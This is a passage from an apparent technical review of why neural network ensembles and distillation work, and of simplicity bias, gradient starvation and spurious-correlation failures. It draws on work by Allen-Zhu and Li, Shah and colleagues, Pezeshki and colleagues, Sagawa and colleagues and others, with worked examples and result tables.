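Each class has several filters with small random weights, so each filter starts with slightly different inner products with v₁ and v₂. The activation is a smoothed ReLU, which is proportional to z⁴ for small positive inputs and linear for large ones. While a filter's inner product a with a feature is small, it therefore grows at a rate c·a³, where c depends on the feature's size and frequency. The two features compete as signal and noise do in the two-patch data, except that here both are useful.

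The solution is a(t) = a₀/√(1 − 2c·a₀²·t), which takes off at time 1/(2c·a₀²). If v₁ starts 10% ahead of v₂, then v₂ would need 21% more time to take off. When v₁ takes off, v₂'s inner product has reached only 2.4 times its starting value. Little gradient then remains for v₂, even if a different filter started closer to it, because all the filters for a class share one loss. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022), a later theoretical paper, uses the same kind of growth rule in one of its proofs.

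The two features need not be equally strong. If v₂ is larger or more frequent, so that its c is 21% higher, the network still learns v₁ first whenever v₁'s a₀ is more than 10% larger, because the take-off time depends on c·a₀². Allen-Zhu and Li allow one feature to be consistently larger than the other and show that random initialisation can still make a network learn the smaller one first. If one feature were far stronger, nearly every network would learn it, and networks with different seeds would no longer learn different features.

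Allen-Zhu and Li call the features that win this competition the "lottery winning" set. This set depends only on the random initialisation and includes one feature for almost every class. With many classes, each network misses about half the features, so the networks have almost the same accuracy even though they have learned different features.

### Why averaging recovers both features

A class-1 example might contain v₂ but not v₁, along with the class-2 feature v₃ at weight 0.1. If four of ten networks have learned v₂ and the other six v₁, the average output is 0.4 for class 1 and at most 0.1 for class 2, so the ensemble classifies the example correctly. A majority vote could misclassify it, because six of the networks detect no class-1 feature. Averaging works because networks that recognise a feature respond strongly, while the others respond weakly or not at all.

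The ensemble fails on such examples only if too few of its networks have learned the feature. If each network learns v₁ or v₂ with equal probability, the chance that all ten learn the same one is 1 in 512. The number of networks the theorem requires grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of classes. Both features here are core features, but averaging would include spurious features just as readily, so a gain on ordinary test data doesn't guarantee a gain under distribution shift.

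### What the soft labels add

A training label names only one class, whereas an ensemble's output is a soft label because it gives a value for every class. On a class-1 example with both v₁ and v₂, plus v₄ at weight 0.1, the ensemble's outputs for the two classes are in the proportion 2 to 0.1. A single network that has learned v₃ but not v₄ does not respond to v₄, so its outputs are in the proportion 2 to 0.

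The softmax function converts outputs of 2 and 0.1 into a probability of 13.0% for class 2, and outputs of 2 and 0 into 11.9%. The difference is small, but if v₃ and v₄ are equally likely to be the trace, it occurs in about half of all class-1 examples. The student has to learn v₄ to remove this difference, and it learns v₂ from class-2 examples in the same way. A network trained on the true labels needs v₂ and v₄ only for the few examples that lack the other feature of their class, and it can memorise those. With soft labels, the student needs both features for a large share of the training set, including examples that it already classifies correctly.

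Distillation combines two losses, one measuring the student's error on the true labels and the other its difference from the teacher's outputs. Engineers usually divide the outputs by a "temperature" first, so that small values count for more. Allen-Zhu and Li instead cap large outputs, which is easier to analyse, and their distillation term only raises outputs that are below the teacher's. Their argument relies on the teacher having learned more features than the student would learn alone, so it does not apply to weaker teachers.

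In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. In the theorem, two networks F and G first train independently on the labels. Each learns one feature for almost every class, and for about half of the classes they learn different ones. F then continues training to match G. It keeps its own features and adds G's, so it has both features for those classes and misses a quarter of all features instead of half. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore describe self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two networks followed by distillation.

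### The error levels in the theorems

The formal model has k classes with two features each, and every input has k² patches. The features are perpendicular unit vectors. Every patch can contain small traces of any feature, each with weight up to 1/k^1.5. Across the patches, these traces can add up to √k, which would overwhelm a linear classifier. The smoothed ReLU suppresses them because it is nearly flat just above zero.

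Let μ be the share of single-view examples. The table gives the test errors that Allen-Zhu and Li prove for large k, all with perfect training accuracy. The last column applies these results to the introductory example, where μ is 20%. This is only an illustration, because the theorems assume a much smaller μ.

| Training method | Test error | If μ were 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | about 10% |
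| Ensemble | at most 0.001μ | at most 0.02% |
| Student of the ensemble | at most 0.001μ | at most 0.02% |
| Self-distilled network | at most 0.26μ | at most 5.2% |

The self-distillation result needs the extra assumption that the two features of a class have nearly equal weight in multi-view examples. Otherwise, networks would learn one feature more often than the other, and two networks would more often learn the same one.

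### Ensembles and distillation on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the theory in 2020 on ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers. They trained ten networks per architecture, averaged them, and distilled the average into a single network. They also trained the sum of several networks as one model from the start. For comparison, they repeated all of this with kernel models, which compute fixed random features from an untrained network and learn only how to weight them. In the table of CIFAR-100 test accuracies, the last number in some names is a width factor.

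| Model | Single | Ensemble of 10 | Sum trained jointly | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Kernel model (ResNet-10-4) | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% | 27.6% |

The kernel models also benefit from averaging, so an ensemble gain alone is not evidence of multi-view learning. But they do even better when trained jointly, and distillation transfers none of the gain. Averaging only gives them a larger pool of fixed features. The neural networks show the opposite pattern. Joint training lowers accuracy for the narrow networks and barely helps the wide ones, though memory limits allowed only four to six copies of the wide networks.

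The multi-view account can explain why joint training fails. When the networks are summed and trained jointly, they share one loss, so once any of them has learned v₁, there is little training signal for any of them to learn v₂. In an ensemble, each network has its own loss, so which feature it learns depends on its own random initialisation. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) offers a rival explanation, attributing the failure to an interaction between the networks that it calls learner collusion.

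The theorem predicts that a distilled student will match its ensemble, but across the six ResNets that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, the student kept 40% to 84% of the ensemble's gain, with the wide networks keeping the most. Ensembles of students also fit the theory only in part. Averaging ten students raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, roughly to the level of the original ensemble, whereas it would have added nothing if every student had learned all of the features. The students therefore still differ from one another, though less than networks trained on the labels do.

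### No gain on Gaussian-like inputs

Another common explanation for why ensembles help is that averaging cancels random differences between networks. If this were the whole explanation, averaging should help on almost any dataset. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this on 112 synthetic datasets with ten classes each. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution or a mixture of several, and used small random networks to assign the labels. Some datasets had 10% of their labels wrong, and some had a gap between the classes. For each dataset, they trained ten networks of each of several types.

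Averaging had almost no effect. In the simplest case, with normally distributed inputs and a linear labelling rule, the best single network reached 80.3% and the best ensemble 79.6%. The best ensemble did not beat the best single network by one percentage point or more on any of the 112 datasets. Individual networks' accuracies varied more than on CIFAR-100, so averaging had more random variation to cancel.

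However, this comparison is stricter than the one on CIFAR-100, because Allen-Zhu and Li compared the ensemble with the best of ten networks here and with the average network there. The best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviations here were mostly between 0.5 and 1 point, so the comparison could hide a gain of about one point over the average network, but not one of three to five. The experiment is good evidence that the structure of the data matters, but it doesn't identify multi-view structure as the cause, because photographs differ from Gaussian inputs in many other ways.

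### Do photographs contain several views?

For more direct evidence, Allen-Zhu and Li cut a trained ResNet in the middle, kept the lower part fixed, and trained new upper parts from scratch on its output channels. They divided the channels into eight groups and gave each of eight new upper parts a different group. For comparison, they averaged the channels in sets of eight and gave all eight upper parts the same averaged channels. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracies for a cut after the second of the ResNet's three blocks.

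| Network and input | Single network | Ensemble of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-28-2, all 64 channels | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-28-2, a different eighth each | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-28-2, same averaged channels | 68.9% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-28-4, all 128 channels | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-28-4, a different eighth each | 74.9% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-28-4, same averaged channels | 75.2% | 79.1% |

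A single ResNet-28-4 lost 3.6 points when it received only an eighth of the channels, but the ensemble lost only 0.1. With averaged channels, single networks lost about as much accuracy, but the ensemble recovered much less of the loss because its members all lacked the same information. An ensemble can therefore combine different partial evidence about the same image. But the experimenters gave each network different evidence, whereas in an ordinary ensemble the differences have to come from random initialisation. Each channel can also respond to patterns anywhere in the image, so the groups of channels may hold overlapping information instead of separate views such as wheels and headlights.

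Allen-Zhu and Li also published heat maps in which ten ResNet-34 networks rely on different parts of the same car. As *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) points out, they gave no method for estimating which views a given network uses on a given image. That paper proposes one and reports that networks whose predictions rest on more such views are more accurate. The method finds views separately for each image, but images that a network classifies as cats often have a view in common, the eyes. Such shared views resemble the class-wide features in the multi-view model, though the two are defined differently.

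If random starts leave some useful features unlearned, pushing the members of an ensemble towards different features should help. *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (2022) does this and reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 than ordinary ensembles of ten networks, with 80.3% against 80.1% for the narrowest network and 84.1% against 83.6% for the widest. Ordinary ensembles also levelled off as they grew to 20 networks, while the new method kept improving. These results fit the multi-view account, but the gains are small.

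### A test that contradicts the model

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tested the account on 20 ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Each network was trained on a random 45,000 of the images. They treated the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer as its features, and counted features from different networks as the same if they were strongly correlated across the test images. This left 680 distinct features out of a possible 1,000, so the networks had learned partly different features.

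In the multi-view model, the easiest images are those with the most views, because every network recognises at least one of them. Jiang and colleagues instead found that the ensemble was more confident about images with fewer features. These images also looked alike, whereas the images with the most features included unusual objects and rare viewpoints. A few features appeared in many images and many networks, while a long tail of rare features appeared in few of either.

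Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a different model, in which "dominant" images contain a few common features and "rare" images contain many uncommon ones. A network learns features in proportion to their frequency, classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and guesses otherwise. In their default two-class setting, 70% of images are dominant, each with 5 of its class's 20 common features, and the rest are rare, each with 10 of its class's 180 uncommon features. A network that learns 7 common and 3 uncommon features per class classifies about 96% of dominant images correctly, but only 58% of rare ones.

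Ensembles still have an advantage in this model. The chance that a single network has learned none of a rare image's features is 84%, but the chance that all of ten independent networks have learned none of them is about 18%. The model is therefore consistent with the central idea of the multi-view account, that networks make different errors because they have learned different features, but it changes the claim that most images contain all the features of their class. Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, Jiang and colleagues assume how networks pick features rather than deriving it from gradient descent.

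The contradiction also depends on how one counts features. Jiang and colleagues count every direction in which an image scores highly, regardless of which class it supports. An image with many features may therefore be hard to classify because it contains evidence for several classes. In the multi-view model, only features of the correct class make an image easier to classify.

### Self-distillation has a rival explanation

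The evidence for the multi-view account is weakest for self-distillation. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) reasoned that if a student adds its own features to its teacher's, then a student of that student should add still more. They ran three rounds of self-distillation on CIFAR-10, using each student as the teacher for the next. The table gives mean accuracies over three runs for training that gave equal weight to the true labels and the teacher's outputs. "Augmented" means they randomly altered the training images.

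| Network and training images | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, plain | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% |
| ResNet18, augmented | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% |
| VGG16, plain | 94.39% | 94.50% | 94.26% | 94.16% |
| VGG16, augmented | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.36% | 96.39% |

In every row, the first round raised accuracy and the second lowered it. With two equally likely features per class, the share of missing features should fall from a half to a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth, so each gain should be half the previous one. After its first gain of 0.27 points, the plain ResNet18 should have gained about 0.13 more, but it lost 0.24. Allen-Zhu and Li had also noticed that repeated rounds add very little. Their theory is compatible with diminishing gains, but not with losing nearly all of the first gain.

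The evidence is less clear than this table suggests. The predicted gains are about as small as the variation between runs, and with two other weightings of the losses, the augmented ResNet18 improved in all three rounds, to 97.44% and 97.43%. Pham and colleagues also count a student's failure to ever match its ensemble teacher as evidence against the multi-view account, although the student improved as they enlarged the ensemble from two networks to nine. Averaging the networks from successive rounds worked less well than averaging independently trained ones, as the multi-view account would predict, because a student that inherits its teacher's features has less to add to an average.

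Pham and colleagues' own explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima. A minimum is flat if the loss changes little when the weights change slightly, and earlier work had linked flatness to better generalisation. They measured flatness using the second derivatives of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the first student was flatter than its teacher, and later students fluctuated around the first student's level. These flatness measurements match the pattern in accuracy better than a steadily growing set of features does.

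But flatness does not reliably predict accuracy either. A network trained with a method designed to find flat minima was sharper than the plain ResNet18 student but more accurate, at 96.25%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the first student was slightly sharper than its teacher but more accurate, at 95.9% against 95.2%. The second student was by far the flattest of the four networks, but less accurate than the first.

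## Which feature does a network prefer when several predict the label?

In the multi-view model, the two features of a class are about equally easy to learn, so the random starting weights determine which one a network learns. When one feature is much easier than the others, networks with different random starts tend to settle on the easy one, even if it is less reliable. This is simplicity bias, the tendency of a training method to learn simpler predictive features first, or to use them alone. A network that only learns the simple feature first will learn the others with more training, but one that uses it alone fails as soon as that feature stops predicting the label.

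### Slabs and joined images

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which each coordinate is a separate feature of known complexity. In a linear coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. The classes alternate along the 5-slab and 7-slab coordinates, so separating them takes four and six cuts respectively. In one dataset, one coordinate is linear and the other 49 are 5-slab. In another, one is 5-slab and the other 49 are 7-slab. Any single coordinate is enough to determine the label.

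They also made an image version by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class joins a zero to a car, and every image in the other joins a one to a truck. The digit is the simple feature and the vehicle is the complex one.

After training, Shah and colleagues randomised either the simplest feature or all the others, and used the AUC to measure how well the network's outputs still ranked one class above the other. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

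| Dataset | Simplest feature | AUC with simplest feature randomised | AUC with all others randomised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear and 5-slabs | Linear coordinate | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slabs | 5-slab coordinate | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Joined images | Digit | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the slab data, and four standard image classifiers trained on the images, all relied on the simplest feature alone. Randomising the other features barely changed even the size of the networks' outputs. With 249 complex features and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple one.

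The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of training examples. GoogLeNet, one of the image classifiers, reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone.

### Why the linear coordinate wins at the start

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result. In their theorem, the linear coordinate equals the label y. The 3-slab coordinate is 0 when y is −1, and 1 or −1 with equal chance when y is 1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. After a fixed number of gradient steps, a ReLU network with one hidden layer classifies almost every new example correctly. Its weights on the slab coordinate have hardly moved from their starting values, and its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large.

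The first gradient step shows where the factor √d comes from. A hidden unit's weight on a coordinate changes in proportion to the average of y times that coordinate over the examples on which the unit is active. For the linear coordinate, this product is always 1, so every active example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the slab coordinate, the values 1 and −1 cancel unless the unit is active more often on one than on the other. The noise coordinates mostly determine when the unit is active, so the weight on the slab coordinate, one of d small weights, changes the difference in how often the unit is active on the two values by only about 1/√d.

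Unlike a linear classifier, a ReLU network can use this slab coordinate, but its weights must move some way before the coordinate produces a useful gradient. By then the linear coordinate has brought the margins close to 1, where the hinge loss used in the theorem falls to zero. The proof covers only this short period of training. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* later rigorously defined simplicity bias for networks of this kind and established the bias under that definition.

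### The cost in robustness and accuracy

A network that relies on one feature is easy to fool. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small change that would ruin a network's accuracy when added to every input. In the dataset with a linear coordinate and 5-slabs, 99.6% of the change they found fell on the linear coordinate, and in the joined images, 99.3% fell on the digit. Changes found for one network also reduced other networks' accuracy, because they all relied on the same feature. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all d coordinates would withstand changes about √d times as large in Euclidean norm.

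Monitoring a network's confidence may not reveal that most of the input no longer matches the label, because the outputs stay the same when every complex feature is random.

Using the simplest feature alone can also lower accuracy on ordinary test data. To show this, Shah and colleagues made the linear coordinate uninformative in 10% of examples. The best classifier using only that coordinate was then right 95% of the time, while a classifier using any one of the 49 7-slab coordinates could be right every time. They trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each.

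| Data | Accuracy across the six networks |
| --- | --- |
| Training set | 98.4% to 99.9% |
| Test set | 94.0% to 94.9% |
| Test set, all slabs randomised | 94.1% to 94.6% |
| Test set, linear coordinate randomised | 49.7% to 49.8% |

The networks also fitted most of the uninformative training examples, but they memorised them and did not learn a rule that worked on new ones. Stronger weight decay prevented memorisation, but training and test accuracy then both stayed at 95%, so the networks still did not learn the slabs.

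The networks could learn the slabs from 40,000 examples when the linear coordinate was absent, but this does not show that they could learn them from 4,000. This limits the comparison because, when the linear coordinate is present, it soon accounts for about 36,000 of the examples, and only the other 4,000 or so still provide a strong training signal for learning anything else.

Ensembles did not help with this kind of data. When half of the linear values were uninformative, ensembles of three, five and ten networks reached 75% accuracy, the same as single networks, because all the networks misclassified the same examples. On a dataset made only of 5-slab coordinates, different networks learned different coordinates. Single networks again reached about 75% because the training set was small, but averaging five networks raised accuracy by roughly 15%, and averaging ten raised it by roughly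 20%. This agrees with the multi-view account, in which ensembles help only if the random initialisation can change which feature a network learns.

### Reliability against ease of learning

To estimate how easy different image features are for a network to learn, Hermann and Lampinen froze a network with random weights and trained a linear classifier on its upper layers to identify an object's colour, shape or texture. Colour was the easiest to identify, followed by shape and then texture.

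They then trained networks on images in which two of these features always predicted the label. The trained networks again represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. In some layers, the less clearly represented feature was harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. The order was the same in AlexNet and ResNet-50.

Hermann and Lampinen tested how reliable an easy feature must be before a network prefers it to a hard one. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. Half of each string held an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a hard feature that depends on combinations of digits (an exclusive-or, or XOR). The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's reliability varied from 50% to 100%. When the easy feature was close to chance, a five-layer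 network relied on the hard one. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network gradually shifted towards it, unlike the all-or-nothing pattern in the slab data. At 80%, the network already preferred the easy feature, even though the hard one was more reliable.

The two features in this experiment need different kinds of computation. Hermann and colleagues instead kept the computation the same and varied only the features' size and reliability, which they treat as availability and predictivity. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the spurious feature was larger but no more reliable. They trained eight-layer networks on 3,200 examples and measured each network's bias relative to the optimal classifier on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means the same bias as the optimal classifier.

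When both features were 90% reliable, the networks favoured the larger one. When the spurious feature was large enough, they favoured it even though it was less reliable than the core feature. In one example that Hermann and colleagues plot, the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones when the spurious feature was 64 times as large as the core feature and 85% reliable. Networks with linear activations were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a clear bias.

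Hermann and colleagues found the same effect with images. They drew a square whose colour was the core feature and a circle whose colour was the spurious one, and varied the circle's area. When the two colours were equally reliable, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was less reliable. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the objects in front of them, so this may be one reason classifiers rely on backgrounds.

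Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as a linear model on fixed features, to explain the role of the activation function. They measure how sensitive the learned function is to rescaling each feature. In a linear network, the sensitivity is the same for both features, whatever their sizes. In a ReLU network, it is greater for the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's size and μ sets its reliability. The value of μ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. A ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to an 85% reliable spurious feature than to a 90% reliable core feature if the spurious feature is more than about 1.24 times as large.

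That figure shows the direction of the preference but not its strength. The difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the features vary little within each class. The experiments are better evidence of how large the bias is.

### Gradient starvation

One explanation for these preferences is that a network stops learning one feature once another fits the training examples. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this "gradient starvation" after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

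The basic mechanism needs only a linear classifier and two features that both always give the right label. Let feature A have length 3 and feature B length 0.5, and let a and b be their contributions to the margin. The logistic loss again scales every example's gradient, here by g = 1/(1 + exp(a + b)). If all weights start at zero and the steps are small,

- a grows at the rate 9g
- b grows at the rate 0.25g

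Both rates contain the same g, so b is always 1/36 of a. As a grows, g shrinks towards zero, so b grows more slowly even though B still predicts every label.

Without A, b reaches 1 after a training time of about 11, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. With A present, b reaches 1 only when a reaches 36. By then g is about 10⁻¹⁶, and the training time is about 10¹⁵. In principle A only delays the learning of B, but no one could train for that long.

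With weight decay, b stays small when A is present, however long training runs. If the loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights, training converges to a point where b = 0.25g/λ. Making A larger increases the total margin at that point, which lowers g and therefore b. For λ = 0.01, b ends at about 2.3 if B is the only feature, but at about 0.14 if A is also present.

Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens in the neural tangent kernel approximation with two classes and two features of unequal strength that share training examples. It does not happen if each feature belongs to a single example of its own, because fitting one example then has no effect on the gradient from another. The "features" in the theorem are the main directions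 of variation in the kernel, weighted by the labels, and they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as a colour or shape.

They demonstrate the effect with two classes of points arranged as interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. After a small shift opened a gap of 0.1 between them, a straight line could separate the classes. The network then used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training) and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident through one feature, so the gradient does not vanish. Its success supports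 the proposed mechanism.

Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that neglecting the weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature still predicts the label at test time.

### When is the bias total?

The worked example suggests that networks neglect the harder features almost completely when the easy feature fits every training example, as it did in the main slab datasets and the joined images. Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, so their results do not rule out very slow learning of the harder features afterwards. Somewhat longer training would probably have made little difference, though, because the gradient shrinks so quickly.

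When an easy feature predicts the wrong label for some examples, those examples keep a large gradient, and the network can learn a more complex feature from them. This fits the gradual shift that Hermann and Lampinen found. But the network can also memorise those examples instead, as it did when the linear coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the data.

Using squared error instead of logistic loss does not always remove a network's preference for larger features. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that squared error makes networks more robust because it avoids gradient starvation. But if both features predict the label perfectly, training stops under squared error too. In the worked example, it stops when a + b reaches 1, with b at only 1/37. If the features sometimes disagree, the best linear fit under squared error does not depend on their sizes, because a larger weight can make up for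 a smaller feature. Size then affects only the order in which the features are learned. This explains why Hermann and colleagues' linear networks, trained with squared error, were nearly unbiased, whereas the linear classifier trained for one step on the three-part dataset followed the larger feature completely. But Hermann and colleagues' ReLU networks were biased under squared error as well, so the vanishing gradient of the logistic loss cannot be the only cause.

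The bias in the slab data was already at its maximum, and it persisted when the architecture, the activation, or the scale of the starting weights was changed. It also persisted when SGD was replaced with Adam or RMSProp, though this may not hold for optimisers of a different design, such as Muon. The depth effect that Hermann and colleagues found is easier to see in their data because the bias there can take intermediate values.

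Simplicity bias can do harm even if it only affects the order in which a network learns features. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can hurt performance on some groups of examples just because one group is more complex for the network than another, even when the groups are equally common and the data contain no obvious shortcut.

The speed of early learning also does not identify every shortcut a network has learned. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) studies shortcuts through the functions that the neural tangent kernel learns fastest, and measures the availability of each candidate label. A shortcut's measured availability rose when it agreed more often with the true label, so unlike the designed datasets of Hermann and colleagues, this measure does not separate ease of learning from reliability. In a test on Waterbirds,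 a set of images of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, two shortcuts affected the classifier, but the measure missed the one that the network learned more slowly than the true label.

Which feature a network prefers also depends on its initial weights. Shah and colleagues first trained a network on 7-slab coordinates alone, then replaced a coordinate the network did not use with a linear one and continued training. The network kept using the slabs but also began to use the linear coordinate, possibly because its loss was not yet zero. When they started instead from an equal mixture of the trained weights and random weights, the network ended up using only the linear coordinate.

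## Why do networks fail when the data shift?

Simplicity bias explains why a network relies on a spurious feature when that feature is simpler than the core feature and fits every training example. In the three-part dataset, however, each feature needs only one threshold, and the spurious feature predicts the wrong label in 50 of the 500 training examples. A classifier could fit all 500 using the core feature alone. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that cause failures even in such easy cases, and some of these mechanisms do not require a spurious correlation.

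### Memorising the exceptions

If a linear classifier trains on the three-part dataset with logistic loss for a very long time, its weights approach the direction of the max-margin classifier, which gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. We can therefore predict the result of long training by comparing the squared norm (squared length) of the weights that different strategies need to reach that margin.

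A classifier that uses only the core feature, 0.5y, needs a weight of 2 to reach a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 4. The alternative is to use the spurious feature, 3s, and memorise the exceptions:

- A weight of 1/3 on the spurious feature gives the 450 majority examples a margin of 1. It adds 1/9, or about 0.11, to the squared norm.
- The same weight gives the 50 minority examples a margin of −1, so each needs another 2 from its own noise. The noise vector has squared length 100, so adding 0.02 times that vector to the weights supplies the 2. This adds 0.02² × 100 = 0.04 to the squared norm.

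Memorising 50 exceptions adds 2, for a total of about 2.11, well below the core feature's 4. With 100 exceptions, the total would be about 4.11, slightly above 4.

The true optimum mixes these two strategies. It uses both features in part and takes the rest of each example's margin from the noise. The table gives the optimum for 500 examples, assuming the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular.

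| Minority examples | Core only | Shortcut and memorisation | Best mixture | Core's contribution to the output | Shortcut's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 4 | 2.11 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.11 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 4 | 10.11 | 2.22 | 0.56 | 0 |

With 50 exceptions, the shortcut outweighs the core feature on a new minority example, and the classifier is almost always wrong. With 100, the core feature slightly outweighs the shortcut, and the classifier is right about nine times in ten. The two contributions are equal at about 78 exceptions. Comparing the pure strategies gives the right tendency but puts this turning point at about 97.

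Nagarajan and colleagues trace this kind of failure to a "geometric skew" in the data. Without the spurious feature, a classifier needs larger weights to fit the whole training set than to fit the minority examples alone. In the three-part dataset, the smallest squared norm for such a classifier is 2.22 on all 500 examples but only 0.44 on the 50 minority examples. Using the spurious feature to fit the majority therefore keeps the weights smaller. In their coloured-digit data, the more closely the colour matched the label in training, the less accurate a max-margin classifier was on the reversed test set.

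In the three-part dataset, the core feature is hard to use because it is small. Sagawa and colleagues study a case in which noise makes the core feature hard to use. In their first synthetic dataset, the core coordinates alone give the wrong label for about 16% of examples. A classifier that relied on them would have to memorise roughly 480 of the 3,000 training examples, while one that relied on the spurious coordinates would have to memorise only the 300 minority examples.

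They prove a version of this for data with one core number, one spurious number and many noise coordinates. The squared norm of the shortcut strategy grows with the number of minority examples, while the squared norm of any classifier that doesn't use the spurious feature grows with the size of the whole training set. With enough noise coordinates, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. A classifier without noise coordinates, trained so that each group counts equally, misclassifies less than a quarter of every group. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples and an extreme imbalance, with at most one minority example in every 2,001 training examples.

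By this argument, larger models should do worse on minority groups because they can memorise more. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on their synthetic data, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. They weighted the training loss so that each group counted equally. The table gives the test error on the worst group.

| Dataset | Best smaller model, with some training errors | Larger models with no training errors |
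| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Larger models had lower average test error on all three datasets. Their error rates were highest on the smallest groups, such as blond men in CelebA, even though they had fitted every training example from those groups. On the synthetic data, larger models had the lowest worst-group error when the spurious feature was replaced with noise, and also when the groups were equal in size. Both results support the memorisation account.

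*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* notes that this harm from model size applies to training that gives extra weight to minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group errors at every model size without that weighting. The weighting helps small models because they can't fit every training example. A linear model that can fit them all approaches the same max-margin classifier with or without the weighting.

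### Slow decay of the shortcut

Without the noise coordinates, a model cannot memorise examples in the three-part dataset. The max-margin classifier then ignores the spurious feature, since any weight on it would lower one group's margin. But gradient descent takes a very long time to reach that classifier.

Let b be the spurious feature's contribution to the margin on majority examples and c the core feature's contribution. The spurious feature is large, so b rises quickly until the opposing gradients from the majority and minority examples cancel. Once c is large, they cancel at b = ½·log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1. c grows only logarithmically with training time, because the gradient shrinks as the margins grow.

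After a training time of about 40, c overtakes b and the classifier gets the minority examples right. But b remains 22% as large as c at time 1,000, when c is about 5, and 9% as large at time one million. The remaining weight on the spurious feature matters if the shift makes that feature larger as well as reversing it. At time 1,000, a reversed spurious feature about 4.5 times its training size is enough to change the prediction.

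Nagarajan and colleagues call this cause a "statistical skew" because it comes from the unequal numbers of majority and minority examples. They show that in their easy-to-learn tasks, linear classifiers rely on the spurious feature only if the data have a geometric skew, a statistical skew or both. They also demonstrate the effects of both skews on fully connected networks and ResNets, but their proofs cover only linear classifiers.

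### Early dominance in a nonlinear network

In a nonlinear network, a shortcut learned early can also slow learning of the core feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a two-layer ReLU network. They train both layers on a new random batch at each step, so the network can't gain anything by memorising individual examples.

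Each input has d numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the XOR rule. The third number is the spurious feature, which matches the label in all but a minority share λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random. A single threshold on the third number predicts the label correctly in a share 1 − λ of examples, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the first two can compute the XOR rule.

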